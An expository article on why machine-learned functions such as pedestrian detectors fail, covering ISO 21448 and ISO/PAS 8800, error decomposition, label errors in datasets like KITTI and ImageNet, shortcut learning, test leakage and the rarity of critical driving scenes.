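# Insufficiencies of machine-learning functions: training data, distribution shift and limits of representation

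## Learned functions, their insufficiencies and the path to harm

Machine learning produces a computer function from examples instead of rules written by hand. In supervised learning, developers collect inputs together with the outputs they consider correct, and a training algorithm adjusts a function until it roughly reproduces those outputs. The function can run exactly as built and still give wrong outputs. Its training data may have been faulty or incomplete, the conditions it operates in may differ from that data, or no function of the chosen kind may come close enough to the one its developers wanted. Safety engineers call such weaknesses functional insufficiencies, as distinct from software bugs and broken hardware.

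A pedestrian detector finds people in images from a car's front camera. Its input is an image, represented as a grid of several million numbers, and the correct output is a list of boxes, one around each person. The target function maps every possible image to its correct list. Nobody can write this function down, which is why developers use machine learning and also why it is hard to show that the detector is safe. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, counts the use of training data in place of a detailed specification among the main difficulties of safety assurance.

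The developers first choose a model class, which is the set of all functions that a network of a given design can compute as its adjustable numbers, the parameters, vary. Training selects one of these functions, called the learned function, using a loss L(f(x), y) that measures how far the output f(x) for an image x is from the correct output y. Images and their correct outputs occur with certain frequencies (dry streets more often than snow, adults more often than wheelchair users), which make up a probability distribution. The developers want to minimise the expected loss under this distribution, called the risk, R(f).

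Since nobody knows the distribution, developers gather a training sample of n labelled images and minimise the average loss on it instead:

(1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) describes empirical risk minimisation, which assumes that the examples are independent draws from the true distribution. If they are, and if the model class is not too complex for the sample size, a low average loss on the sample implies a low risk.

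For a car, the relevant distribution is that of its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the system is designed to operate, such as road type, weather, region and time of day. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) points out that engineers describe an ODD in words, while the network receives pixels. A description such as "urban streets, daylight, light rain" defines the distribution of images only very loosely.

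### Insufficiencies, bugs and hardware faults

The car industry has separate standards for the two kinds of problem. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, which occur when a component breaks at random or a designer or programmer has made a mistake. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), deals with hazards that remain in a system free from such faults. For example, a function may be unable to perceive its surroundings correctly or may handle variations in sensor input badly. ISO says such causes are particularly relevant to machine learning.

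ISO defines a functional insufficiency as either an insufficiency of specification or a performance insufficiency. Electric scooters illustrate an insufficiency of specification. Abrecht and colleagues note that nobody foresaw the arrival of these scooters, that many detection datasets do not contain them, and that a detector would generally label the rider a pedestrian. This label does little harm unless a planning component uses it to predict that the rider will move at walking pace. Performance insufficiencies are more familiar. For example, the specification requires the detection of half-hidden people, but the detector often misses them.

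The distinction between functional insufficiencies and bugs is partly a convention. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, but separates the two because they call for different measures. Under ISO 26262, engineers assume that the intended function is safe and look for deviations from it. When the detector misses a person behind a parked van, there may be no deviation to find. The released parameters are in memory, the arithmetic is right, and every car of the same model would miss the same person in the same image. Burton observes that the established methods against pointer errors or divisions by zero still suit the software that trains and runs the model, but are poorly suited to finding performance limits in the model itself.

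ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, but Abrecht and colleagues illustrate the standard's reasoning with an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to mislead a neural network. In their example, the patch makes a detector miss a stop sign. The choice is defensible because the underlying weakness, brittleness, also appears under ordinary changes in light, weather and sensor noise.

### From a cause to harm

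An insufficiency can remain in a system for years without effect until a triggering condition, a specific circumstance in the scene, activates it. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) describes an example that does not involve machine learning, a driver-assistance system whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. The system works as intended on an empty bend, but if there is a slower vehicle ahead in the same lane, the radar detects it late.

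In ISO's model, when an insufficiency in one element of the system is activated, that element produces a wrong or inadequate output, called an output insufficiency. This output contributes, alone or together with wrong outputs from other elements, to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle, and this behaviour creates the hazard. Harm follows only if the scenario puts somebody in danger and nobody regains control in time.

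Suppose the detector's training images contain hardly any people carrying large objects (the cause). The learned function then depends too heavily on a visible torso (the insufficiency). A man crosses the road with a mattress under his arm (the triggering condition), and the detector draws no box around him (the output insufficiency). If the radar does not compensate for the miss, the car keeps its speed, and the man is hurt unless he jumps back or a driver brakes.

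Each of these steps can fail to happen. Abrecht and colleagues imagine a new road sign that means stop and that the network was not trained on. The network may classify it as a different sign that also means stop, so the car behaves correctly even though the output is wrong. Some accidents require two insufficiencies at once. ISO describes a motorway assistant that still relies on an attentive driver and uses a camera to check the driver's attention. For harm to occur, one triggering condition must send the car on a wrong path, another must prevent the camera from detecting inattention, and the driver must actually be inattentive.

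ISO also sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether the system behaves hazardously in them and whether the developers know about them. A child stepping out from between parked cars is a known scenario, and it counts as unsafe until the developers have shown that the system handles it. Engineers can make known unsafe scenarios safe by changing the system or restricting where it may drive. They can only search for unknown unsafe scenarios, in the hope of making that area smaller. Abrecht and colleagues point out that developers must therefore show during validation that the residual risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and check their estimate of that risk by monitoring the system in the field after release.

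For AI components, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends both older standards. It also covers systems outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance but does not perceive its surroundings. Clause 6.7.1 restates the chain, and *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) quotes the core of it: a triggering condition activates a fault or a functional insufficiency, an "AI error" results, and the error can propagate through the AI system. Faults and insufficiencies thus share one chain, although engineers still treat them by different methods. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) follows this division in its example of a traffic-sign detector. It deals with errors from functional insufficiencies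 and assumes that hardware failures and faults in the computing platform have been addressed separately.

ISO/PAS 8800 also requires a safety analysis that identifies the errors, faults and insufficiencies in the chain. Priyadershi and colleagues argue that SHAP, a popular tool for explaining model outputs, cannot provide this analysis because it returns a ranked list of input features, which does not show the direction from cause to effect. In one failure from their tests on a driving model, SHAP ranked the actual cause, a change in brightness, eighth. Their argument depends on a strict reading of what the standard means by cause and effect, and they acknowledge that other readings would favour no particular method.

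This wording may change, because ISO lists ISO/PAS 8800 for revision and the British edition of ISO 21448, BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is under review.

### Where insufficiencies come from

ISO 21448 describes what happens once an insufficiency exists. To explain how insufficiencies arise, Burton adapts an older model of dependable computing, in which faults cause erroneous internal states and these cause failures. In his version, limitations in the training data or the model's architecture cause insufficiencies, which certain inputs then expose as wrong outputs. A post-processing stage may catch a wrong output, for example by comparing it with data from a second sensor. An error counts as a safety-related failure only if this stage fails to compensate for it and it can lead to an unsafe action.

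Burton's examples of causes include a lack of scalable oversight, which means that people can check only a small part of what the system produces. No team can inspect every one of the detector's boxes in millions of images. Another cause is distribution shift, where the images in operation follow a different distribution from the training data. Burton also lists insufficient knowledge of the input domain. At worst, a limitation in the architecture means that the model cannot represent the target function, so no setting of the parameters would give the right outputs.

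Burton separately classifies exacerbating factors, which are conditions that weaken the measures against insufficiencies. One of his examples is a lack of certain classes of training data that developers need to correct a bias. The scarcity of critical scenarios, situations in which a wrong output is likely to cause serious harm, also fits this category because it leaves developers without the examples they need to correct a weakness in the detector and the test cases that would expose it. The distinction between cause and exacerbating factor is a fine one, since the same scarcity can also create the gap in the training data, but it helps explain why collecting more data may fail as a remedy even after engineers have found the right cause.

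Abrecht and colleagues, all at the supplier Bosch, use a different classification. They list fourteen "safety concerns", which they define as sources of functional insufficiencies in a deep neural network, and sort them into four groups.

| Group | Concerns include |
|---|---|
| Open-world context | an ODD that nobody can specify in full; data that do not cover it; shift over time |
| Data and dataset preparation | leakage between training and test data; poor labels; biases; mismatch between the sources of development data and the operating domain |
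| Network characteristics | side effects of design choices; unreliable estimates of uncertainty; brittleness; incomprehensibility |
| Analysis and evaluation | gaps between what developers intend, specify and build; performance measures that ignore safety |

The groups were defined by source, partly so that a company could assign each one to the right team, and partly because very different triggering conditions can lead to the same wrong output. For example, a missed pedestrian may result from a bad label or a new camera, and the remedy for one does not fix the other.

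Compared with Burton's model, the list mixes causes of error with obstacles to finding errors. Poor labels can make a detector wrong, while incomprehensibility prevents engineers from finding its errors but does not cause them, at least not directly. Burton therefore classes the lack of explainability as an exacerbating factor. The same applies to most of the group on evaluation. Abrecht and colleagues also disagree with Burton on substance. They treat deep networks as universal approximators, able to fit any function, so the concerns named above do not include an inability to represent the target function. Whether a network of a fixed, practical size can represent it is a separate question.

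The field has not settled on one list of insufficiencies. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) use five headings: lack of generalisation, efficiency, explainability, plausibility and robustness. Other accounts give efficiency less prominence, but a correct bounding box that arrives too late for braking is also a failure. They divide causes into "nature", such as properties of the architecture, and "nurture", such as biased data or poor labelling, and expect nurture to be easier to fix. Jama Software (2025), a vendor of engineering tools, reports a similar division in ISO/PAS 8800 between data-related and design-related causes.

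### Splitting the error into parts

Learning theory offers a more exact way to divide the blame. Four functions are needed. Let b be the best function of any kind for the given inputs, c the best function in the model class, s the function in the class with the lowest average loss on the training sample, and t the function that training actually delivers. R stands, as before, for risk under the distribution behind the training data, and R′ for risk under the distribution in operation. Then, provided these best functions exist,

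R′(t) = R(b) + [R(c) − R(b)] + [R(s) − R(c)] + [R(t) − R(s)] + [R′(t) − R(t)]

Everything on the right except R′(t) cancels, so the equation holds by arithmetic alone. It expresses error in operation as the sum of irreducible error, approximation error, estimation error, optimisation error and the change due to shift.

The table uses invented numbers for the detector's miss rate, which is the share of pedestrians it fails to find. A detector could miss no one by reporting people everywhere, so the comparison assumes that every candidate has the same rate of false alarms on the training distribution.

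| Term | What it means for the detector | Miss rate (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible error, R(b) | The image does not show enough of the person for any function to decide | 0.5% |
| Approximation error, R(c) − R(b) | No network of this design can do better | 0.3 points |
| Estimation error, R(s) − R(c) | A finite sample points to the wrong member of the class | 0.6 points |
| Optimisation error, R(t) − R(s) | Training stops at a different function from the best one on the sample | 0.3 points |
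| Error in testing, R(t) | Sum of the above | 1.7% |
| Change due to shift, R′(t) − R(t) | Streets, weather or cameras differ from the data | 2.8 points |
| Error in operation, R′(t) | Total | 4.5% |

The detector would miss 170 out of 10,000 pedestrians drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and 450 out of 10,000 on the road. This difference of 2.8 percentage points depends on how the mix of conditions changes between the training data and the road.

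Approximation error cannot be negative, because b is by definition at least as good as c. Estimation error cannot be negative for a similar reason, but the last two terms can be. If training stops early, the resulting function may do worse than s on the sample but better on new images, since s may have fitted accidental features of the sample. A detector whose developers filled the training set with difficult night scenes may well meet easier conditions in service, in which case the shift lowers its error.

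Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, define the optimisation term differently, as the gap on the training sample between the average loss that training reached and the lowest one available in the class. This gap is never negative. They combine it with a worst-case allowance for the difference between sample and distribution to get an upper bound on the error, which is useful for proving guarantees. The identity above is exact but contains quantities that nobody can observe. A test on fresh data estimates the 1.7% as a whole but doesn't show how much of it a bigger network or more images would remove.

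The parts also affect one another. A richer model class lowers the approximation error but, in the classical analysis, makes the estimation error harder to control. Wrong labels in the sample move s away from c, which adds to the estimation error. Shift can change even the irreducible part. At night, for example, the camera image contains too little information for any function to detect some people who would be visible by day. This difference is included in the shift term because R(b) refers to the training distribution.

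### Why a low average error is not yet safety

All of these quantities are averages over pedestrians, and very different detectors can have the same average of 1.7%. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 pedestrians in a test are close to the car and in its path. One detector misses 1 of these 200 and 169 of the others, while another misses 60 of the 200 and 110 of the others. Both miss 170 people in total, but the second misses 30% of those the car is about to hit.

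The usual loss functions cannot separate these two because they compare the output with the correct output without accounting for the situation. In Varshney's formal terms, the loss depends on f(x) and y, whereas the harm an error does to people may also depend on x. Abrecht and colleagues start from the engineer's definition of risk as exposure times severity. The frequencies in the data reflect exposure, but severity has to be added by weighting the loss or including more examples of the dangerous cases. Otherwise, a common classification loss penalizes mistaking a person for road surface much as it penalizes mistaking a bus for a truck.

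Varshney also objects that average loss addresses only risk, whereas he defines safety as reducing both the risk of harmful events and the uncertainty about them. Where the training distribution has very low probability, the sample may contain no examples. The learned function still returns an output there, but that output depends on assumptions built into the model's design rather than on evidence. Such regions barely affect the average because they are rare. He adds that a deployed system meets a finite number of cases, so the error its users experience can be far above the expected error. These problems matter little for a service that chooses the compression of video packets, which makes billions of decisions with little at stake in each, but they do matter in a medical diagnosis or when a pedestrian is in front of a car.

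A requirement for a detector therefore has to specify where errors may fall. Hawkins derives a requirement that a car correctly detect stop signs in 95% of the frames in which a sign stands within 80 metres on its planned path. He bases this on how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be tolerable and how many frames the car needs to respond safely. The distance limit partly accounts for the severity of errors. But if engineers check the 95% only as an average over all frames, a detector that always detects nineteen of twenty signs and never detects the other would pass, provided each sign appears in the same number of frames. Burton suggests limits that would exclude such a detector, such as a maximum number of successive errors or an equal distribution of errors across classes of input.

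## Errors and omissions in the training data

A requirement to find 95% of pedestrians within 80 metres does not define "pedestrian", which might or might not include a cyclist, somebody sitting at a bus stop, or a person of whom only an arm shows behind a van. Safety engineers use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what society expects of a function and what its developers have written down as technical requirements. The gap is hard to close for perception. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) cites evidence that rules can only partly define human categories, and that examples are needed to complete the definition.

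Developers therefore fill the gap with labelled images. KITTI, a set of street scenes from 2012 that researchers still use to train and test driving detectors, has separate classes for pedestrians, sitting people and cyclists. Its guidelines set a minimum box height of 25 pixels, and its annotators marked some areas "don't care" and left the objects there unlabelled. A detector trained on KITTI learns these choices, although nobody wrote them as safety requirements. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) write in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* that the data encode the requirements that developers want the model to embody. Wrong or missing labels therefore make those requirements wrong or incomplete.

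A training set is a poor substitute for a specification. It covers only its own examples, while a written rule can cover infinitely many inputs, and training fits those examples whether or not they are correct. Salay and Czarnecki weighted the verification and testing methods recommended in ISO 26262 by how strongly the standard recommends them, and found that about half no longer apply without a specification, even if engineers can read the model's internals. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) adds that many projects reuse data collected for another purpose, which makes it hard even to define what the data cover.

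### How wrong labels arise

*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 specialists from six companies and four research institutes about labelling for driving systems. The 18 types of error it lists include carelessly drawn boxes and mistakes caused by fatigue, but many start before labelling begins, because instructions are ambiguous, annotators do not know what the labels are for, and work passes between companies that use different tools and standards. One interviewee described doubt over whether a pedestrian on a scooter was relevant. Another complained that annotation teams get no feedback while they work, so they repeat their mistakes. The researchers dropped every problem that came up three times or fewer, so the list may omit rare errors with serious effects.

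Causes such as unclear labelling rules matter because they lead many annotators to make the same mistake. An unclear rule about vans affects the labels of thousands of vans, whereas a random slip affects only one.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose that annotators mislabel a share e of the images in a task with C classes. If the wrong labels scatter evenly, each wrong class receives only e/(C − 1) of the labels for a given kind of image, while the correct class keeps 1 − e. Minimising the average loss pushes a classifier towards the most frequent label, so in principle it can still learn the correct answer as long as

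1 − e > e/(C − 1), which means e < (C − 1)/C.

With ten classes, the correct label for a class remains the most common one until 90% of that class's labels are wrong, provided the mistakes are spread evenly over the other nine classes. If all the mistakes go to the same wrong class, the limit falls to 50%.

*Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (Peng and Jin, 2025) compares the effects of random and systematic label errors on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Peng and Jin made half of the training labels wrong but lengthened training so that the network saw as many correct labels as before. With random errors, accuracy on clean test images fell from about 95% to 85.35%. When every wrong label was the class after the correct one in the list, accuracy fell to 40.72%. Peng and Jin explain that random errors pull the parameters in many directions and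 largely cancel out, while systematic errors all pull the same way.

Accuracy collapsed only at the 50% limit. With a third of the labels wrong, it was 89.19% for random errors and 87.99% for systematic ones. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) had similarly reported that networks cope even with structured errors as long as the correct label stays the most likely by a small margin.

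The limit of half the labels being wrong applies to each kind of image separately, so errors can exceed it for one kind even though few real datasets have half their labels wrong overall. If annotators skip most people who are more than half hidden by parked cars, "no pedestrian" becomes the majority label for those people, even if they make up only 1% of the dataset. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) reports experiments consistent with this reasoning, in which errors that depended on an image's features did more harm than errors that depended only on its class.

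*Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) describes training on the unfiltered search results behind CIFAR-10, where the keyword "Mouser", meant to find cats, returned mostly toy guns and pictures from an electronics distributor. These natural errors did less harm than random ones at about the same rate, probably because toy guns look like nothing in the test set, so labelling them as cats hardly interferes with learning to recognise real cats. The overall error rate is therefore a poor predictor of the damage. It matters more whether the wrong labels are concentrated on the kinds of input the detector will receive on the road.

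### Error rates in standard datasets

The best-known audit is *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021). Trained models flagged suspicious labels in ten popular test sets, and five crowd workers judged each flagged example, or a sample of them for the largest sets. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for a collection of doodles. In ImageNet, a large set of photographs, 2,916 of 50,000 labels were wrong, or nearly 6%. Experts then checked images that the models had not flagged and judged 16% of those labels wrong too, which puts the total closer to 20%. More than half of these extra errors were in images that show several things, for which a single label is inadequate.

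Northcutt and colleagues also compared 34 networks on the ImageNet images whose labels they had corrected. The large network NASNet ranked first on the original labels of these images but 29th on the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. They suggest that larger networks learn the annotators' habits more closely. Part of the effect may come from how they selected the images. An image counted as correctable only if the crowd preferred a label that a ResNet-50 had suggested, which favours networks that resemble it. Over the whole test set, correcting the labels barely changed the rankings.

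In object detection, missing boxes are a bigger problem than wrong classes. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) relabelled the pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images, which originally had 896 pedestrian boxes. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to all of KITTI's object classes and to three other datasets. The results depend heavily on which objects count.

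| Audit of KITTI | Objects counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Penquitt and colleagues, 2025 | Clear pedestrians at least 25 pixels tall, outside "don't care" areas | 18% missing or badly placed |
| Penquitt and colleagues, 2025 | Pedestrians of any size, anywhere, including doubtful ones | 49% missing or badly placed |
| Penquitt and colleagues, 2026 | All visible objects of every class, anywhere | 41.5% missing |
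| Penquitt and colleagues, 2026 | Clear objects of every class at least 40 pixels tall | Missing boxes equal to 2.4% of the original labels |

Most of the missing objects are thus small, partly hidden or in areas that KITTI's annotators left out on purpose, and many are not people. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) corrected 97 KITTI images by hand and added 430 boxes, of which 425 were cars and 3 were pedestrians. It also adjusted 42 pedestrian boxes.

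Omissions of this kind are reflected in detectors' behaviour. In the 2026 study, YOLOv8-L, a detector trained on KITTI's original labels, had an average precision of 74.7% against those labels and 26.7% against the new ones. (Average precision combines the share of objects found with the share of reported boxes that are correct.) Grounding DINO, which detects objects from class names given as text and does not need training on KITTI, rose from 29.2% to 39.4%. Penquitt and colleagues interpret YOLOv8-L's drop as a bias towards the original training data.

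Much of the drop probably reflects KITTI's conventions rather than its annotators' mistakes, so it would be unfair to say that YOLOv8-L is that much worse than its published score suggests. But the reason for an omission makes little difference to safety, because a detector that has learned to ignore distant cars will miss them whether the annotators skipped them by rule or by accident.

### Limited oversight and labels from models

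Checking all the data for errors would take too much time to be a practical remedy. In the 2025 audit, annotators spent on average about 104 seconds drawing each box and another 125 seconds deciding whether it held a pedestrian. At that rate, a million boxes would take more than 30 years of one person's working time. The lack of scalable oversight that Burton describes is largely this problem of having too much data to check.

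The 2025 team concluded that low-quality correction introduces more errors into a dataset than it removes. When the team asked eleven people per box the single question "Is the object a pedestrian?", the answers introduced several hundred new errors. Asking separately whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing took twice as many answers but gave more stable labels.

Software can direct people to the labels most likely to be wrong, but it can find missing labels only for objects it detects. Of 330 missing or badly placed pedestrian labels, one detector found at most 186 and another 260, and under looser criteria up to 66% of the errors were missed. People missed by both the annotators and the detector stay unlabelled. *AutoVDC* (2025) describes a checker built on vision-language models, which process images and text together. It flagged 39 genuine errors in KITTI test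 annotations, such as vans labelled as cars and boxes around objects almost invisible to the camera. These are all faults in existing boxes, whereas finding a missing box requires searching the whole image.

Some outputs are too hard for people to judge, however much time they have. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) points out that radiologists do not routinely or accurately diagnose Covid-19 from a chest X-ray alone. A radiologist therefore cannot tell from the image whether a classifier is right.

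Developers increasingly save labour by letting a model write the labels. Abrecht and colleagues count these pseudo-labels among the sources whose quality developers must examine. A model tends to repeat an error on every similar image, so its errors are usually systematic. Peng and Jin tested the effect on text by letting a half-trained model write some of the target outputs. When the model wrote half the targets, the test loss rose by 31.5% for translation and by 17.9% for summarising news articles. They attribute the smaller rise for summarising to the longer input, which gives the learner more information. When the model wrote only 9% of the targets, the test loss for translation still rose by about 8%.

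Human review catches only some of the errors in machine-proposed labels, because annotators in doubt tend to accept the proposal. Penquitt and colleagues (2026) compared annotators' answers with and without a proposed class. Showing the proposal raised the share of annotators who chose that class by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects, but they found no such effect for KITTI's street objects. The bias therefore seems to depend on how ambiguous the objects are.

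### Shortcut learning

Even if every label is correct, a model can learn a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but has no reliable connection with it in the world. Abrecht and colleagues mention a network that classifies a picture of a monkey as a person once a guitar is pasted onto it. A plausible explanation is that guitars in training photographs usually appear with people. A pedestrian detector might likewise rely on zebra crossings.

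*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, 2018) is a classic study of networks that screen chest X-rays for pneumonia. It used 158,323 images: 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health, 42,396 from Mount Sinai in New York and 3,807 from Indiana. The researchers trained networks on images from some hospitals, then tested them on new images from the same hospitals and on images from elsewhere. In three of five comparisons, the networks performed significantly worse on images from the outside hospitals.

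In one test, neural networks identified the hospital system an X-ray came from, and even the department, with extremely high accuracy. This information helps a classifier predict disease if disease is more common in some places than in others. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) explains one way this can happen: staff use portable scanners at the bedside of seriously ill patients, so an image with traces of a portable scanner is more likely to show disease.

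A hypothetical example shows how much such a clue can raise a network's test score. Suppose that a test set holds 1,000 patients from each of two hospitals, and that 300 have pneumonia at hospital A but only 10 at hospital B. A network that ignores the lungs and scores everyone from A higher than everyone from B will rank a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it in 78% of pairs, counting ties as half. The network looks like a fairly useful diagnostic tool, but it does no better than chance at either hospital alone.

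Patients and equipment also differ between hospitals, so the lower scores at outside hospitals do not by themselves prove that the networks used this shortcut. The recognition test makes that explanation much stronger because it shows that the clue was available and easy to learn.

During the pandemic, developers often took Covid-19 images from one source and other pneumonia images from another, and *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* shows that networks can tell the two apart by traces of the source. When both groups came from the same hospital system and were processed alike, the classifier still beat chance on unseen sources, but only modestly. Some real signal remained, though far less than the original scores might have suggested. According to the paper, other shortcuts can survive even within one hospital.

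### Underspecification

Several functions may also fit the same dataset equally well. Suppose every pedestrian in the training and test images shows both legs and a head. One detector may rely on legs and another on heads, and both will get the same score. They will behave differently only on the road, when a parked car hides somebody's legs. D'Amour and colleagues popularized the term underspecification for this situation, in which models with equal test scores behave differently in use. Abrecht and colleagues describe why this matters for safety, since two networks can perform equally by their loss functions and still have completely different, non-obvious insufficiencies.

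A function that relies on the scanner type and one that relies on the appearance of the lungs may score similarly on images from the same hospitals. Small choices, such as the random values from which training starts, can then decide which function the developers get. Shortcuts such as relying on the scanner type are therefore common.

In a mild example from the 2026 relabelling, two detectors of different design, RT-DETR-L and YOLOv8-L, had nearly the same average precision on the Cityscapes dataset's street scenes under the original labels (38.2% and 38.1%). Under the more complete labels, they had 42.5% and 44.4%. The gap is small, and only the labels changed, not the streets, but a team choosing between the two based on the original labels would have had no reason to expect it.

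A retrained detector may pass the same test as its predecessor and still fail where its predecessor did not. Evidence about one trained network therefore does not necessarily apply to the next, even if the data and design are the same.

### Leakage between training and test data

A test estimates performance on new inputs only if its inputs are new to the model. Leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the training process. This can easily happen by accident with video, because a car's camera records many frames per second. A developer who assigns frames to the training and test sets at random will put nearly identical pictures of the same pedestrian in both. A detector can then score well by recognising that particular person and street.

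Abrecht and colleagues also describe a less obvious form of overlap between training and test data, in which the images differ but come from the same parts of a city. Cityscapes avoids this by assigning each city to only one of its sets. Medical datasets can be split by patient for the same reason. The 112,120 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health came from 30,805 people, so a random split by image would put many patients in both the training and test sets.

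Leakage can happen even if no image appears in both the training and test sets. If developers test fifty versions of a detector on the same test set and keep the best one, its score is too optimistic because they used that set to choose it. Hiding the test set from developers helps, but repeated scores still reveal a little about it. Abrecht and colleagues cite work suggesting that developers may still choose the right model this way, but that the reported performance becomes unreliable. That is tolerable in a competition but not in a safety case, which depends on the absolute figure.

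### Errors that the test data share

The same annotators usually label the training and test data, following the same instructions and using recordings from the same streets. Any systematic error in the training data is therefore likely to be in the test data too, where a detector that reproduces the error is scored as correct.

The hypothetical detector from the previous section had a tested miss rate of 1.7%. Suppose that 500 of every 10,000 pedestrians are more than half hidden, and that the annotators skipped them in both the training and test sets. The detector misses 1.7% of the 9,500 labelled people, about 162, and 450 of the 500 unlabelled ones. The measured miss rate is still 1.7%, but the true rate is 612 in 10,000, or 6.1%. The 50 hidden people whom the detector finds count as false alarms, so engineers who tune it to reduce false alarms may remove those correct detections.

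More test images labelled in the same way would only make the engineers more confident in the wrong number. To find the error, they need evidence obtained differently, such as labels made under other instructions, data from a second sensor, or images from sources not used in training. Even careful relabelling can miss objects. The new KITTI labels of 2026 are based on at least eleven opinions per object, but when experts searched a sample of the images, 11.6% of the visible objects still had no box.

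## Scarcity of critical scenarios

A detector can learn dangerous situations badly because they are rare, even with perfect labels and a perfectly representative sample. Suppose critical scenes, such as a child running out from between parked cars, make up 0.03% of the training and test data. A detector that fails in all of them loses only 0.03 percentage points of accuracy, less than it would lose by failing in one of every thousand ordinary scenes.

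Rare scenes also have little influence on training. The training algorithm changes the parameters in small steps. Each step uses a gradient, which is a measure of how a small change in each parameter would affect the average loss on a batch of examples. With 256 scenes per batch, about 93% of batches contain no critical scene. Most of the others contain only one, which contributes one of the 256 terms in the average.

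The imbalance is somewhat less severe in practice, because a scene that the detector gets wrong usually produces a larger gradient than one it handles well. Once ordinary scenes become easy, the remaining failures have more influence on training. But training then relies repeatedly on the same few critical scenes, and the network may memorise them instead of learning what they have in common.

### The curse of rarity

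In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) extend this into a general argument about deep learning. Driving involves countless combinations of weather, roads and human behaviour, and safety-critical events are so rare that most driving data contain very little information about them. Collecting more of the same kind of data mainly adds examples of ordinary driving.

Their argument compares two ways to estimate the gradient. Let Y be one component of the gradient for a random scene, with mean μ, and let ρ be the share of critical scenes. Let Z equal Y in critical scenes and zero in ordinary ones. Liu and Feng assume that the contributions of ordinary scenes average out to zero, so Z also has mean μ. They also assume that Y² is on average equally large in both kinds of scene, which gives E[Z²] = ρE[Y²]. It follows that

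Var(Z) = ρE[Y²] − μ² ≤ ρ(E[Y²] − μ²) = ρVar(Y)

With ρ = 0.03%, the usual gradient has the same mean as one computed without ordinary scenes but at least 3,300 times the variance, because the ordinary scenes add only noise.

The amount of data needed also grows faster than the rarity of critical scenes. If critical scenes become ten times rarer but each remains equally informative, μ falls to a tenth. Estimating the gradient over all scenes with the same relative precision then requires a hundred times as many scenes. If the gradient is computed from critical scenes alone, ten times as many scenes must be collected, because that yields the same number of critical scenes as before.

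For a pedestrian detector, the two assumptions hardly hold at the same time. Liu and Feng consider the one about Y² most plausible at the start of training, when the parameters are still random. But at that point the detector is still learning from ordinary scenes what people look like, so the contributions of those scenes do not average out to zero. They may do so later, but by then most ordinary scenes produce small gradients and add less noise. Liu and Feng write that neither assumption needs to hold exactly. Their own example is a different task, in which a model learns to steer simulated traffic to provoke a test car. The argument is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for the factor of 3,300.

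Existing methods for unbalanced data offer limited help. According to Liu and Feng, these methods usually handle ratios below 1,000 to 1 between common and rare classes, whereas the ratios in safety-critical perception often exceed a million to one. Harm may also require a series of errors. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame may detect her in the next, so the danger lies in missing her for many consecutive frames, which is much rarer than a single miss. The problem gets worse as cars become safer, because they get into fewer of the situations they need to learn from.

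Liu and Feng (2022), in a preprint of the same article, explain that training needs near misses as well as crashes, because the model has to learn from responses that avoided a crash as well as from those that failed. Even a recording of a crash may contain nothing informative until another road user does something dangerous.

### Types of scene that the sample has missed

There are many kinds of critical scenes, and some kinds do not occur in the sample. Developers can still use the Good-Turing method to estimate how often their system will encounter scenes of these unseen kinds.

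Suppose that scene type u has probability p(u) and that developers draw n scenes independently. The sample misses this type with probability (1 − p(u))ⁿ. The expected total probability M of all unseen types is therefore

E[M] = Σ p(u)(1 − p(u))ⁿ

The same type appears exactly once with probability n·p(u)(1 − p(u))ⁿ⁻¹. If F₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once, then

E[F₁]/n = Σ p(u)(1 − p(u))ⁿ⁻¹

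The two sums are almost identical, so the Good–Turing estimate F₁/n is a good estimate of M. Intuitively, a scene whose type appears nowhere else in the sample would have been new if it had come last.

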